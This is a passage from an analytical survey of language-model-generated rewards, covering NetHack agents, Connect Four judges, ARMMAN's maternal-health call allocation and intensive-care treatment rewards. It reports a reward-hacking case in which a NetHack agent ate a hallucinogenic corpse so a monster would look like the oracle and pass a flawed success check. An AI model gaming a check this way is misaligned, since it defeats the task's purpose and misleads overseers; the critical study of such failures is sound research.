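Motif's agent also treated the pet that accompanies the player more as a person would. The score-trained agent killed its pet 99.4% of the time, because the kill earns points and a living pet takes kills the agent could have had. The agent trained on Motif's reward alone killed its pet 33.4% of the time, though the rate varied widely between training runs.

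Changing the prompt changed the agent's priorities. A prompt to prefer gold raised the amount collected by 106%, one to prefer combat raised kills by 150%, and one to prefer going downstairs raised descents by 17%. The combat prompt made no exception for pets, and "Really attack the little dog?" was among the game messages whose ranking rose most under it.

Klissarov and colleagues also used tasks with a sparse reward of 50 for reaching a certain place. Agents trained only on the game's reward, or with an added bonus for novelty, never reached the third or fourth dungeon level in the tasks that required it. Agents trained with Motif did, most often when they also received the game's reward. On the easier task of reaching the second level, the agent with the novelty bonus eventually did best.

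These results relied on an earlier dense reward, because the messages came from games played by agents trained for a billion steps on the game score. Zheng and colleagues object that such a reward often doesn't exist.

### An oracle on the first level

In the hardest task, the agent has to find the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. No earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. With both Motif's reward and the game's reward, the agent succeeded in about 30% of attempts.

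When the researchers looked at how it succeeded, they found that it almost never left the first level. It had learned a different route to the reward:

1. The agent survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which made it hallucinate.
3. It found another monster and avoided attacking, even if the monster attacked.
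4. Under hallucination, monsters take on the appearance of other characters. If the agent survived long enough, the monster beside it eventually looked like the oracle, and the game counted the task as complete.

The loophole was in the success check, which people had written before Motif existed, so even a perfect reward for exploring the dungeon would not have fixed it. The check accepted any nearby character that looked like the oracle, even if it was a different character.

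Motif's reward helped the agent find the loophole. Motif rewarded the agent for killing monsters, and its highest-scoring messages included offers to eat a corpse. An agent that survives, fights and eats what it kills will sometimes hallucinate by accident. The game's reward of 50 would then reinforce whatever led to the false success. This account fits the evidence, although Klissarov and colleagues did not test each step separately.

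They call the general problem "misalignment by composition". Two rewards each lead to acceptable behaviour when used alone, but training an agent on their sum produces behaviour that defeats the purpose of the task. Neither the agent trained only on Motif's reward nor the one trained only on the game's reward learned the hallucination trick.

The term describes a real difficulty for testing, because testing the two rewards separately would not have revealed the problem. But the game's reward looked harmless on its own mainly because the agent trained on it never got far enough to earn it. A more capable agent might have found the same loophole without Motif. The oracle case is therefore stronger evidence that a helpful reward can make an agent skilled enough to exploit a flawed one than that two sound rewards can combine badly.

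Klissarov and colleagues then closed the loophole by counting success only when the agent was not hallucinating. With both rewards, the agent still learned to find the oracle, though less often than before. So the generated reward could support the intended behaviour, but the original 30% was partly due to the trick being easier.

Rewording the prompt also produced the intended behaviour, even though the loophole remained. The new prompt called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked for their "meaning and obvious effect", and told Llama 2 to comment on its uncertainty. The two prompts meant almost the same thing, but the agent trained on the reward from the new one went down through the dungeon to look for the oracle. On the ordinary score task, the two prompts gave similar results.

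A small change in the prompt's wording can slightly alter many preferences, which shifts the fitted scores and affects which successful behaviour the agent discovers first. The shift matters less when the task is to raise the game score, because many kinds of good play do that. Correcting the success check is a better way to fix a loophole than rewording the prompt, because it addresses the cause, and nobody could have known from reading the two prompts which one would avoid the loophole.

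### Judging while the agent learns

Zheng and colleagues removed Motif's need for messages collected in advance. Their system, ONI, sends messages to the language model while the agent is playing, and training continues without waiting for the answers. They tried three ways of using the judgements:

- A lookup table stores whether the language model called each message helpful. A message it hasn't judged earns nothing.
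- A classifier learns from the same labels and can also judge new messages.
- A ranking model learns from pairs, as in Motif.

The classifier matched Motif on every task except finding the oracle, where it still did fairly well. The lookup table came close, because the same messages keep appearing early in the game. With only 1% of the labels, the lookup table did much worse, while the classifier's performance hardly changed.

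Another test compared the language model's judgements with a reward that takes less computation, based on how similar the words in a message are to the words of the goal. One goal was to collect gold but not kill monsters, and the other was to kill monsters but not collect gold. The two goals share almost all their words, and the word-similarity reward produced nearly identical agents. With rewards from the language model, one agent concentrated on gold and the other on combat.

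ONI's oracle task still used the original success check. Zheng and colleagues note that agents can hack the task, and they include it "for completeness". A higher success rate on it, for Motif or ONI, therefore doesn't show that an agent is better at finding the real oracle.

### From judgement to learning update

The success rate in Motif's oracle task did not show what the agent was doing. A success rate can also fail to show whether the judgements affected the result. *LocusRL* (Luan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tracked a language model's judgements through training in Connect Four, where players drop discs into columns and try to get four in a row.

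Before training, the language model GLM-5.3-Flash scored 9,954 combinations of a position and a move. During training, the system added a move's score to the reward if the exact position was among those scored. The researchers trained two kinds of player, a small neural network and the language model Qwen2.5-3B, each with and without these scores.

Over the first three training runs, Qwen won 65 of 180 games with the scores and 75 without them, which suggested that the scores harmed it. But the whole difference came from one run, in which the ten games won only by the version without scores all followed the same sequence of moves.

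Seven further runs, which differed in their random seeds, gave no consistent answer:

| Effect of the scores on Qwen's win rate | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| 16 to 17 percentage points higher | 2 |
| No difference | 3 |
| About 17 percentage points lower | 2 |

The effect averaged −0.2 points but varied widely in both directions, so someone who trained Qwen only once could have concluded that the judgements helped a great deal, harmed a great deal or did nothing. For the small network, the effect was never more than 1.7 points in either direction.

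Luan and colleagues then checked each stage between a judgement and its effect on play:

- **Were the judgements right?** About 80% of the scores pointed in the right direction. But of 3,444 avoidable tactical mistakes, 556 (16%) received a positive score.
- **Did they reach the player?** In the first three runs, only 34% of lookups for the small network and 43% for Qwen found a stored score. The other moves got no judgement.
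- **Did training use them as described?** The description of Qwen's training implied that bad results would push it away from the moves that led to them. The logs for the seven later runs contradict this. Qwen was learning to copy a teacher's moves, and good results only made it copy them more strongly. In one batch where every game was lost, training still made the teacher's moves more likely, at a fifth of the strength used after wins.
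- **Did the player make the move it chose?** In the repeated losing game, Qwen proposed a full column until its three tries ran out. A fallback rule then played a legal move and missed an immediate win.

The third finding changes what the experiment can show about rewards. If even a lost game makes the teacher's moves more likely, a low score can shrink that increase but may never turn it into a decrease. Luan and colleagues could not determine exactly how the scores were converted into weights, so the effect on individual moves is unknown. They later trained Qwen on its own moves with a verified update. Qwen won 33 of 60 games with the scores and 39 without them, but this difference again varied between runs.

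The hand-written rule used to check the judgements also had to be corrected, because it gave credit for blocking one threat even when the opponent could still win on the next move. A human reviewer noticed the error in two positions where the language model had correctly given the move a strongly negative score. When a language model's judgement disagrees with a test written in code, the error may therefore be in the code.

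The accuracy of the judgements depended heavily on the model and its settings. On 80 pairs of a better and a worse move, GLM-5.3-Flash gave the better move a higher score in 89% of cases, compared with 44% for Mimo 2.5 Pro and 33% for DeepSeek v4 Flash with a short limit on its answers. In many of the errors, the judge gave both moves the same score. A DeepSeek model that was allowed to reason at length was 81% accurate in an earlier test, but each request took more than three minutes on average.

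### A reward can matter without helping

Luan and colleagues ran another experiment with the small network to separate a reward's influence from its usefulness. They used scores from the hand-written rule instead of a language model. One version of the player learned only from wins and losses, another also received the rule's scores, and a third received the same scores with their signs reversed. The researchers trained each version three times.

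| Reward | Games won out of 180 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the game only | 103 | 57.2% |
| Result plus the rule's scores | 84 | 46.7% |
| Result plus reversed scores | 5 | 2.8% |

The player responded to the scores, since reversing them ruined its play in every run. But adding the original scores gave no improvement over rewarding the result alone. With only three runs per version, the drop from 57.2% to 46.7% could be chance.

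One possible reason, which Luan and colleagues did not test, is that a player can get more reward from making progress than from winning, as in the Minecraft example. The rule gives 0.6 for creating a single threat, while the game gives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no discounting. Leaving other scores aside, a player that makes five threats and then loses gets 2, which is more than the 1.6 it would get for making a single threat and winning.

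An experiment that stopped after five updates would not have shown the effect of the scores' signs. At that point, the player won 37% of games with the rule's scores and 39% with the reversed scores, compared with 32% when it was rewarded only for the result.

The researchers also tried language-model judgements in two card games with hidden information, a simplified form of Leduc poker and a bidding game called Goofspiel. Before training any agents, they required the judge to choose the better of two actions in at least 75% of new test positions. It chose correctly in 9 of 24 positions in Leduc. In Goofspiel, it was correct in 7 of 29 with the first version of the reward and 18 of 29 with the second. None of the rewards passed, so the researchers didn't train agents on them.

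A revised Leduc prompt later scored 20 out of 24, but Luan and colleagues did not count this as a pass because all 24 positions had appeared in the data used to develop an earlier prompt. In Goofspiel, the correct answers were sometimes unclear. For 42 of 90 pairs of actions in a later set, both actions could be equally good, depending on which of several optimal strategies the opponent used.

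## Calls to expectant mothers: turning health priorities into reward code

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. Each message lasts a minute or two and fits the stage of the pregnancy or the age of the baby. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line, and about 22% drop out within three months. Health workers therefore also phone some women themselves to encourage them and sort out practical problems, but the programme has far more women than they can call.

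The programme has to decide each week whom to call, and its priorities change, for instance when it moves into a new region. Researchers working with ARMMAN have used language models to turn such priorities into reward code. The reward function divides a fixed number of calls among thousands of people, so a higher reward for one group usually means fewer calls for the others.

### Who should get a call

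The researchers treat the problem as a restless multi-armed bandit. The name comes from slot machines, which are nicknamed "one-armed bandits". A gambler with many machines has to choose which arms to pull. Here each woman is an arm, and calling her is a pull. The bandit is called "restless" because a woman's listening habits can change even if nobody calls her.

A woman counts as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The planner can call only a limited number of women each week. The ordinary reward is 1 for every engaged woman and 0 for every other woman.

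Suppose there is one call to give and three women who might get it:

| Woman | Chance of listening next week without a call | With a call | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular listener | 90% | 92% | 2 points |
| Losing interest | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Rarely reachable | 5% | 6% | 1 point |

The call should go to a woman who is losing interest. A woman who can rarely be reached is the most likely to miss next week's messages, but a call would hardly change that.

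A real plan has to look further ahead, because one call can affect many later weeks. Working out the best plan exactly is impractical for thousands of women, so planners usually rank them by a number called the Whittle index and call those with the highest. If the planner earned an extra reward λ each time it didn't call a woman, her index would be the smallest λ at which not calling her is as good as calling her. If only next week mattered, the three indices would be 0.02, 0.20 and 0.01.

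A reward function can express a priority by changing this ranking. If a woman's engagement earns three times as much reward, her index triples.

Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) review five years of this work in *Decisions and Deployment*. ARMMAN began using the system in April 2022, and it has benefited more than 350,000 mothers. In an earlier seven-week trial with 23,003 women, calls chosen by Whittle index reduced the loss of engagement by 32% compared with no calls. Calls made in rotation reduced it by 5%, which could have been due to chance.

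Engagement is itself a proxy for health. In a later trial, interviewers asked mothers about their health after the birth. When asked whether they were still taking calcium, women whom the system had chosen and health workers had called averaged 0.31, where 1 means yes, and similar women who got no call averaged 0.24. The difference for iron tablets was slightly smaller and less certain. This is encouraging evidence that more listening leads to healthier behaviour, but it is modest because Verma and colleagues highlight three questions from a longer survey.

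All of these trials used the ordinary reward, which values every woman's engagement equally. No language model was involved.

### From a request to a reward

Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, had Google's Gemini Pro write rewards for particular priorities. A user types a request, such as "While still prioritizing all, slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution." The system then works in four steps:

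1. Gemini Pro reads the request and a list of the women's recorded features, such as age group, income, education, language and phone ownership. It writes two candidate reward functions, each a single line of Python.
2. A simulator trains a policy on each candidate.
3. A program calculates what share of all the engagement under each policy came from each group.
4. Gemini Pro compares these shares with the request and picks the better candidate, which goes into the prompt for a second round.

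Unlike Eureka, the Decision-Language Model has no task metric, so the language model has to judge from the group shares whether a policy does what the user asked.

A group's share of engagement can mislead because it can rise even when no one in the group listens more. Suppose older women account for 30 of 100 engaged weeks, and a new policy reduces younger women's total by 20 weeks without helping anyone. The older women's share rises from 30% to 37.5%.

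Behari and colleagues tested the system only in simulation. They used anonymous data from a seven-week ARMMAN study of 7,668 mothers and wrote 16 requests in English. Each simulation sampled 48 women. Only about a fifth of the women in the study received a live call or similar contact, so the simulated effects of calling are rough estimates.

For each request, the researchers also wrote the reward they had intended, which they kept from the language model and used only for scoring:

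score = (result − result of random calls) / (result of the intended reward − result of random calls)

A score of 0 is therefore no better than calling women at random, and 1 is as good as training on the intended reward.

| Reward used for training | Average score over 16 requests |
|---|---|
| Old reward, the same for every woman | 0.57 |
| Generated reward without reflection | 0.87 |
| Generated reward with reflection | 0.93 |

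The scores for individual requests in the appendix average slightly lower, at 0.85 and 0.92. Reflection clearly raised the score for half of the requests, but the score fell for four. The largest gain, from 0.67 to 0.90, was for the request about women who prefer evening calls and had registered through an NGO.

The high scores are weak evidence that the model can judge how strong a preference should be, because the prompt includes a worked example that it could copy. All 16 intended rewards give 0.1 for any engaged woman, plus 2 if she belongs to the favoured group. The example uses the same form and the same two numbers for a different group, so a model could match the intended reward exactly by replacing the group.

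### When "slightly" means 21 to 1

The request to focus slightly on the oldest women shows how much the strength can vary. Behari and colleagues print the intended reward beside two generated ones:

| Reward function | Engaged woman in the oldest group | Any other engaged woman | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 2.1 | 0.1 | 21 to 1 |
| Generated, without reflection | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 to 1 |
| Generated, with reflection | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 to 1 |

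Suppose the rarely reachable woman in the earlier example is in the oldest group and the other two are not. Under the intended reward, her 1-point gain counts as 2.1, and the 20-point gain of the woman who is losing interest counts as 2.0. The rarely reachable woman therefore gets the call, although the call would help the other woman 20 times as much. Under the reward written with reflection, the two gains count as 1.2 and 20, so the woman who is losing interest gets the call.

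A ratio of 1.2 to 1 is probably closer to what most people mean by "slightly". The revised weights are further from the intended ones than the first draft's, although the paper presents this example as reflection refining the weights.

The system still scored 0.99 on this request, but that can't be taken as the score of the 1.2-to-1 reward. The printed function is a single example, while the score averages the middle half of 200 runs, many of which may have used much stronger weights. In a log of another run, Gemini Pro chose a reward with the 0.1 and 2 from the worked example. The score also depends only on what happens to the women, so two rewards with different weights score the same if they lead to the same calls. This probably doesn't fully explain the 0.99, because equal weights scored only 0.41.

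The intended reward is also a strange interpretation of "oldest", because it favours women aged 51 to 60 and very few expectant mothers are that old. A health worker who asked for this might well mean everyone over 35.

### Who is "technically challenged"?

Another request asked the system to infer which women might have technical problems reaching a phone, and to give them a slight preference. The researchers had phone ownership in mind:

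| Reward function | Who gets the extra reward |
|---|---|
| Intended | Women who use a husband's or another family member's phone |
| Generated, without reflection | Women who are illiterate, use a husband's phone or prefer evening calls |
| Generated, with reflection | Women who use a husband's phone and registered through an NGO, ARMMAN or a primary health centre |

The registration condition probably excludes nobody, because those three kinds of organisation account for all the engagement in the printed logs. The last reward therefore favours women who use a husband's phone and leaves out those who use another relative's.

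Behari and colleagues write that the generated rewards have "consistently high precision and recall". Precision here is the share of features in the generated code that are in the intended reward, and recall is the share of intended features that the code includes. The last reward in the table uses four features, one of which was intended, so its precision is 1/4. The intended reward has two features, so the recall is 1/2.

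The paper's figures don't support the claim. With reflection, precision was at least 0.83 on eight requests but at most 0.54 on the other eight. For "technically challenged", precision averaged 0.04 without reflection and 0.06 with it, so the examples the paper prints are much better than usual. Even for a clear request, women who don't own a phone, precision was 0.11 and recall was 0.17.

Code can have low precision and still favour the right women. The data has one feature for women with their own phone and two for women who use someone else's. Code that favours all women without their own phone would pick the right women but get a precision of zero, because it uses the first feature instead of the other two. This may be why the request about phone ownership scored 0.97 despite its low precision.

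Some of the intended rewards are also hard to guess. For women who probably work "early in the morning and late at night", the researchers chose those who prefer calls between 8:30 and 10:30 am or 12:30 and 3:30 pm. For the poorest 12.5%, they chose the lowest income bracket but left out women with no income.

The "technically challenged" request scored 0.92 with reflection. Behari and colleagues suggest that the model found other features that correlate with phone ownership. The old reward, which ignores phones, already scored 0.64 on this request.

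In a printed log for the same request, Gemini Pro chose a reward that gave the most weight to women under 31, then to Gujarati speakers, then to women who use a relative's phone. The outcome report gave the model little reason to reject this reward, since women without their own phone had 66.2% of the engagement under it and 65.3% under the alternative. Anyone reading the code would have noticed the weight on Gujarati speakers, but the simulation couldn't show its effect. Gujarati speakers had 0% of the engagement under both rewards, probably because the sample contained none.

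### Training a model on unclear requests

A model trained for this task can handle unclear requests more carefully, but it still has to infer what the user meant. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model to write these rewards, partly so that a non-profit wouldn't have to send private data to an outside company. For the training data, GPT-4o mini compared the simulated results of pairs of reward functions and chose the function that better fitted the request. It judged each pair ten times because its answers varied.

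The training method gives less weight to close calls. If the judge prefers reward A in six of ten comparisons, the true probability may not be exactly 0.6. One version of the method therefore allows for a range of about 0.45 to 0.75 and trains the model on whichever end goes against its current preference. A model that already strongly favours A trains on 0.45, which makes it less certain.

The printed examples show some improvement. When asked to favour both young and elderly women, a model trained in the standard way also gave extra reward for low education and low income, which the request didn't mention. The cautious model dropped income but kept education. On rewards written by people, the cautious models did better than the standard one but not as well as the Decision-Language Model with the larger Gemini 2.0.

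### Groups the request didn't mention

Even a correctly interpreted request can harm people the user wasn't thinking about. In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) gave the Decision-Language Model the request "Prioritize agents with low income", where "agents" are the women. Engagement rose among low-income women, as intended, but fell among highly educated women.

The number of calls is fixed, so each extra call to a low-income woman is one that someone else doesn't get. The women who lose calls have higher incomes and often more education. A user who looks only at the results by income would miss that calls may also have shifted away from more educated women.

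Requests to prioritise two groups raise a further problem, because the groups may compete for the same calls. When Verma and colleagues asked the Decision-Language Model to prioritise both older women and women with little education, it sometimes strongly favoured one group. For other pairs, it picked a reward when another candidate was better for both groups.

### Letting the user choose the trade-off

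The Social Choice Language Model, which Verma and colleagues developed in response, separates writing the rewards from choosing among them. Gemini Pro writes 20 candidates in five rounds of four, and a scorer rates how well each one serves each part of the request. A formula chosen by the user, called a social welfare function, then combines the ratings to select one candidate.

Suppose a request names two groups. Candidate A scores 9 for the first group and 1 for the second, and candidate B scores 4 for both:

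| Welfare function | A: (9, 1) | B: (4, 4) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (utilitarian) | 10 | 8 | A |
| Product (Nash) | 9 | 16 | B |
| Minimum (egalitarian) | 1 | 4 | B |

The sum can be high despite a poor result for one group if the other gains enough. The minimum depends only on the group that does worse. The product is a compromise between them. If A scored (9, 3) instead, it would win by the product, 27 to 16, but still lose by the minimum.

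All three belong to one family, the generalised p-mean. For scores s₁ to s_n it is

((s₁ᵖ + … + s_nᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which ranks candidates the same way as the sum. As p approaches 0 the ranking matches that of the product, and as p falls towards minus infinity the formula approaches the minimum. A and B tie at p = ½, where A's value is ((3 + 1)/2)² = 4, the same as B's. A scores higher when p is above ½, and B when it is below.

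The scores can come from either of two scorers. The simulator scorer has the Decision-Language Model write a separate reward for each part of the request, then measures how much of each of those rewards a candidate's policy earns. The other, quicker scorer asks a language model to rate each candidate from 1 to 5, based on the code and the simulated results.

Both kinds of score contain errors, and Verma and colleagues prove a limit on how much those errors can reduce welfare. If every score is between α and 1/α times its true value, the chosen candidate's welfare is at least α² times that of the best candidate. With α = 0.9, the loss is at most 19%. The guarantee doesn't help much when the system misunderstands a request, because α can then be far below 1.

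Users can also add goals to the request, such as keeping the results by education level unchanged or keeping total engagement high. Each goal gets its own score, which goes into the same formula.

### What the experiments found

Verma and colleagues simulated 2,100 women over 12 weeks, with 210 calls a week. The women's features and their listening habits without calls came from ARMMAN's data. The researchers invented the effects of the calls because the real data contained too few calls to estimate those effects well. The percentages below therefore compare the methods but don't predict what would happen in ARMMAN's programme.

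For requests that named two groups, the researchers measured how much each group's engagement changed compared with the old reward:

| Method | Both changes added together | Change for the group that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | +6.2% | −5.3% |
| Simulator scorer, sum | +21.5% | +2.2% |
| Simulator scorer, product | +20.6% | +2.1% |
| Simulator scorer, minimum | +11.5% | +2.1% |

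With the simulator scorer, the new system did better on both measures, whichever formula it used. Choosing by the minimum is meant to protect the worse-off group, but it did so no better than choosing by the sum. One likely reason is that the scorer relies on generated rewards, which may define "low income" differently from the final measurement.

The language-model scorer was less reliable. Verma and colleagues write that it still beat the simpler methods, but it didn't do so in all the ARMMAN-based tests. With the product formula, the two changes added up to −0.7%, and the worse-off group lost 9.9%. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) warns more generally that such systems may inherit biases and inconsistencies from feedback in language.

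The results also depend on how many brackets count as "low" or "high". The table counts only the most extreme one, such as the lowest income bracket or the oldest age group. For the simulator scorer with the sum, the combined gain was 21.5% with one bracket per group and 10.6% with two, but with three it became a loss of 3.4%. So a reward can succeed for the poorest women while the broader group of low-income women does worse than before.

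In another test, which also included requests naming a single group, Verma and colleagues measured side effects on features that the request didn't mention. The shift in the last column grows with the amount of engagement that moves between brackets and with how far it moves:

| Method | Change for the favoured groups | Shift in other features |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | +6.8% | 0.302 |
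| The same, asked to avoid side effects | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Social Choice Language Model | +13.1% | 0.316 |
| The same, with side effects scored | +15.4% | 0.099 |

The new system's side effects were as large as the old one's until the researchers added a score for them. Merely mentioning these effects in the Decision-Language Model's prompt hardly reduced them and eliminated the benefit for the favoured groups.

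Favouring particular groups also lowered total engagement, by 6.2% with the Decision-Language Model and 5.4% with the new system. Giving total engagement its own score reduced the loss to 3.9%, but it also cut the gain for the favoured groups from 13.1% to 8.9%.

A score can't replace reading the code. In one printed example, the request is to focus on young mothers, and the generated reward is the woman's state times feature 7. In that prompt's feature list, number 7 is women who completed 6th to 9th grade, and the youngest age group is number 0. In Behari's earlier list, number 7 was the youngest age group, so the researchers may have printed the output of an older prompt. If the system used this reward with the new list, it would reward engagement only from women with that level of schooling.

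### Adding a bonus to the original reward

Xiong and Tambe (2025), in *VORTEX*, object that replacing the whole reward puts the programme's original aim at risk. Their system keeps the reward for engagement and has a language model add a small bonus for calls to favoured groups. They call this reward shaping, but the bonus is meant to change the best policy, whereas potential-based shaping leaves it unchanged.

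In a printed run that favours older women, the bonus is 0.02 for calling an older woman and −0.01 for calling a younger one. A bonus for the call itself adds that amount to a woman's Whittle index. The rarely reachable woman's index would rise from 0.01 to 0.03, still far below that of the woman who is losing interest. A call moves from a younger woman to an older one only if their original indices differ by less than 0.03, which limits the loss from each change. But the bonus applies even if the call makes no difference to the woman.

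In that run, the share of calls to older women rose from 47.6% to 53.3%, and total engagement fell by 0.7%. The automatic feedback then stated that the 50% target had been reached, but also recommended a larger bonus to reach it. The language model left the bonuses unchanged, so the slight further fall in engagement in the next round was random variation.

Xiong and Tambe also compared the two approaches over five rounds with 800 simulated women. Their system steadily increased the favoured group's share, but the Decision-Language Model's results swung widely, and its total engagement once collapsed. They prove that their method settles on an efficient trade-off, but the proof assumes that the language model's feedback points in roughly the right direction on average. The contradictory message in the printed run is a reason to doubt this assumption.

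### What people still have to decide

A user of these systems doesn't have to write code, but someone still has to decide what "older" means and how many weeks of other women's engagement to give up for a preference. A system could ask the user to make these decisions instead of guessing.

Protecting unmentioned groups involves a similar decision. The Social Choice Language Model measures side effects against the results of the old reward, which treats those results as the right starting point even though they may not be fair. In Xiong and Tambe's simulation, the engagement reward alone gave 78% of the calls to high-income women and 22% to low-income women. A rule that kept results by income unchanged would preserve such a gap.

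The number of goals also matters. If a request to favour low-income women comes with two extra goals, to leave the results by age and education unchanged, only one of the three scores reflects that request. Users can weight the goals differently, but they have to choose the weights.

The welfare function is a moral choice as well as a technical one. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) notes that a welfare function's settings reflect judgements about fairness and efficiency, and recommends involving the people affected. At ARMMAN, those people include the women, who don't write the requests themselves. They have some protection because every woman gets the automated messages regardless of the reward function, and any woman can ask for a call by ringing a free number and hanging up.

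A small change in p can lead to a very different policy, and few health workers could say which p they prefer. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) present a method that lets staff choose between policies instead of values of p. It produces a short list of policies that covers every p from 1 down to minus infinity. In an example based on a health programme, three policies were enough to guarantee at least 60% of the best possible welfare for any p. Staff can then compare what each policy would do for women of different ages and levels of education, and pick one.

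## Hospital treatment and satellite routing: rewards in specialised domains

ARMMAN could test its call plans in a trial with thousands of women because an unnecessary phone call does little harm, but a hospital can't let an untrained policy try out drug doses on patients. Researchers therefore learn treatment policies from past patients' records, and they have to choose a reward without seeing how a policy trained on it would treat anyone.

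### Why treatment is a hard case

A patient in septic shock has dangerously low blood pressure because of an infection. Doctors give fluids and vasopressors (drugs that tighten the blood vessels) and adjust the doses for days before they know whether the patient will survive. If the patient dies after 72 hourly decisions, the record doesn't show which of them mattered or whether a different decision would have helped.

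Blood pressure could supply a reward every hour, but it is only a proxy. Vincent and Annoni (2024) report in *Vasopressor Therapy* that the experimental drug 546C88 raised blood pressure in septic shock as expected, yet more patients died. A reward based on blood pressure would have favoured the drug. According to *Therapeutic Strategies for High-Dose Vasopressor-Dependent Shock*, in a trial with 797 patients, 59% of those who got the drug died within 28 days, compared with 49% of those who got a placebo, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

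The records also show outcomes only for the treatments that patients received. An algorithm can estimate what another dose would have done, but the estimate is least reliable for doses that doctors rarely gave. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* that a policy that always picks the highest estimate tends to choose those rarely given doses.

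### How medR builds a reward

Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, had language models write rewards for three kinds of intensive care: fluids and vasopressors for sepsis, ventilator settings, and the dose of continuous dialysis. Their system, medR, works in three steps:

1. A program summarises every measurement in the records, including how often it is missing and how it correlates with death and with treatment. A language model picks the seven most useful measurements and gives a reason for each. The system repeats this and keeps the measurements that most runs agree on.
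2. The language model writes 20 candidate reward functions in Python, using a code template.
3. The system scores the candidates on past patients and selects one.

The prompt specifies three components. The survival component scores each measurement from 0 to 1 by how healthy it is. The confidence component gives less weight to old readings. In the printed sepsis reward, a 12-hour-old reading has a weight of e^(−12/6) ≈ 0.14. The competence component is a penalty that rises with the dose.

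The first two components form a potential, which also fades over time:

Φ(s, t) = decay(t) × sum of (weight × survival score × confidence)

reward = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) − λ × dose cost

This has the form of potential-based shaping, but medR has no other reward to shape, and nothing in the formula depends on whether the patient lives or dies. Over a stay of T hours, the potentials in between cancel as before:

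return = γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state) − discounted dose costs

Xu and colleagues argue that the fading potential forces the agent to stabilise patients early. Under their formula, however, the fading only favours shorter stays. If two patients end in the same state at the same time with the same dose penalties, the agent receives no more reward for one who is stable from the second hour than for one who stabilises in the last hour.

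The penalty for giving drugs can also outweigh the reward for recovery. The sepsis records cover 72 hours around the diagnosis, and the printed reward halves the potential every 48 hours. With γ = 0.99, a perfect final state therefore adds at most 0.99⁷² × 0.5^(72/48) ≈ 0.17. The lowest dose of one drug carries a penalty of 0.0625 per hour, so giving it for the first three hours subtracts about 0.19, more than any recovery could add. A policy that fully maximised this reward would withhold most early treatment.

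The training algorithms prevent the worst of this by keeping the policy close to treatments in the records. Xu and colleagues report that medR's policies tend to give lower doses than policies trained on the usual hand-written rewards, which they consider an advantage. The lower doses could also be undertreatment, and we can't tell which from the records.

### Ranking rewards without new trials

Instead of training a policy on every candidate, as Eureka does, medR calculates how much reward each one would have given to past patients under their doctors' decisions. It then computes three correlations:

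- The survival score compares a patient's total reward with a number that combines survival and stable organ function.
- The confidence score is higher when patients with older readings get less reward.
- The competence score compares the total reward with how much the measurements improved, minus a small charge for the doses.

medR keeps a candidate if no other candidate scores better on one of the three scores without scoring worse on another. It then picks the remaining candidate closest to the best values on all three.

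The survival score counts an hour as stable if the patient's organ failure score is within 2 points of its value on admission. As printed, a patient who improves by 3 points loses credit, just as one who worsens by 3 points does.

A high correlation with survival is also weaker evidence than it seems. Patients who arrive less ill are more likely to survive, so a reward that measures how ill patients were can correlate well with survival even if it doesn't distinguish good treatment from bad.

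### Two simpler baselines

The first simple baseline uses the language model as a judge. The model reads a patient's whole record, including every treatment and whether the patient survived. If the patient lived, it spreads +15 points over the steps it considers decisive, for example 10 for one step and 5 for another. If the patient died, it spreads −15 points instead. All other steps get 0, and the researchers make sure the total is exactly 15 or −15.

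In the other baseline, the model writes a reward function in a single pass, with no revision and no selection from 20 candidates. It gets only the task description and a list of available measurements, without advice on components or an instruction to use a potential.

Xu and colleagues compared these with medR and with three kinds of hand-written reward. The scores below use weighted importance sampling, which counts a past patient more heavily if the new policy would probably have made the same decisions as the doctors. Higher scores, meaning those closer to zero, are better:

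| Reward used for training | Sepsis (7,501 patients) | Ventilation (2,168) | Dialysis (857) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' recorded decisions | −54.50 | −56.94 | −87.61 |
| +100 for survival, −100 for death | −45.34 | −31.06 | −34.95 |
| Hand-written reward for short-term signs | −13.12 | −24.97 | −38.97 |
| Both hand-written kinds combined | −17.73 | −24.30 | −35.57 |
| ±15 spread over steps, GPT-OSS-20B | −17.86 | −20.72 | −38.98 |
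| Single-pass code, GPT-5 | −28.68 | −21.97 | −39.90 |
| Single-pass code, Qwen3-Max | −15.17 | −24.06 | −41.15 |
| medR, GPT-OSS-20B | −12.44 | −18.42 | −39.49 |
| medR, GPT-4 | −12.37 | −18.96 | −34.73 |

When both used the small model GPT-OSS-20B, the ±15 method scored 5.4 points below medR on sepsis and 2.3 below on ventilation, but 0.5 above on dialysis. GPT-5's single-pass rewards trailed the GPT-4 version of medR by 16.3 points on sepsis, 3.0 on ventilation and 5.2 on dialysis, and Qwen3-Max's single-pass rewards trailed it by 2.8, 5.1 and 6.4. The dialysis results are weak evidence of a difference, because the 95% interval for medR with GPT-4 runs from −52.70 to −16.53 and overlaps those of all the other rewards.

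The researchers also measured how often each policy chose the same treatment as the doctors of patients who survived. They highlight the gap on dialysis, where medR scored 66.4% and the ±15 method scored 50.6%. However, medR used GPT-4 in that comparison, while the ±15 method used the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. When medR also used GPT-OSS-20B, it scored 53.8%, and both methods' scores with that model varied by more than 10 points between runs.

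### How hindsight distorts credit

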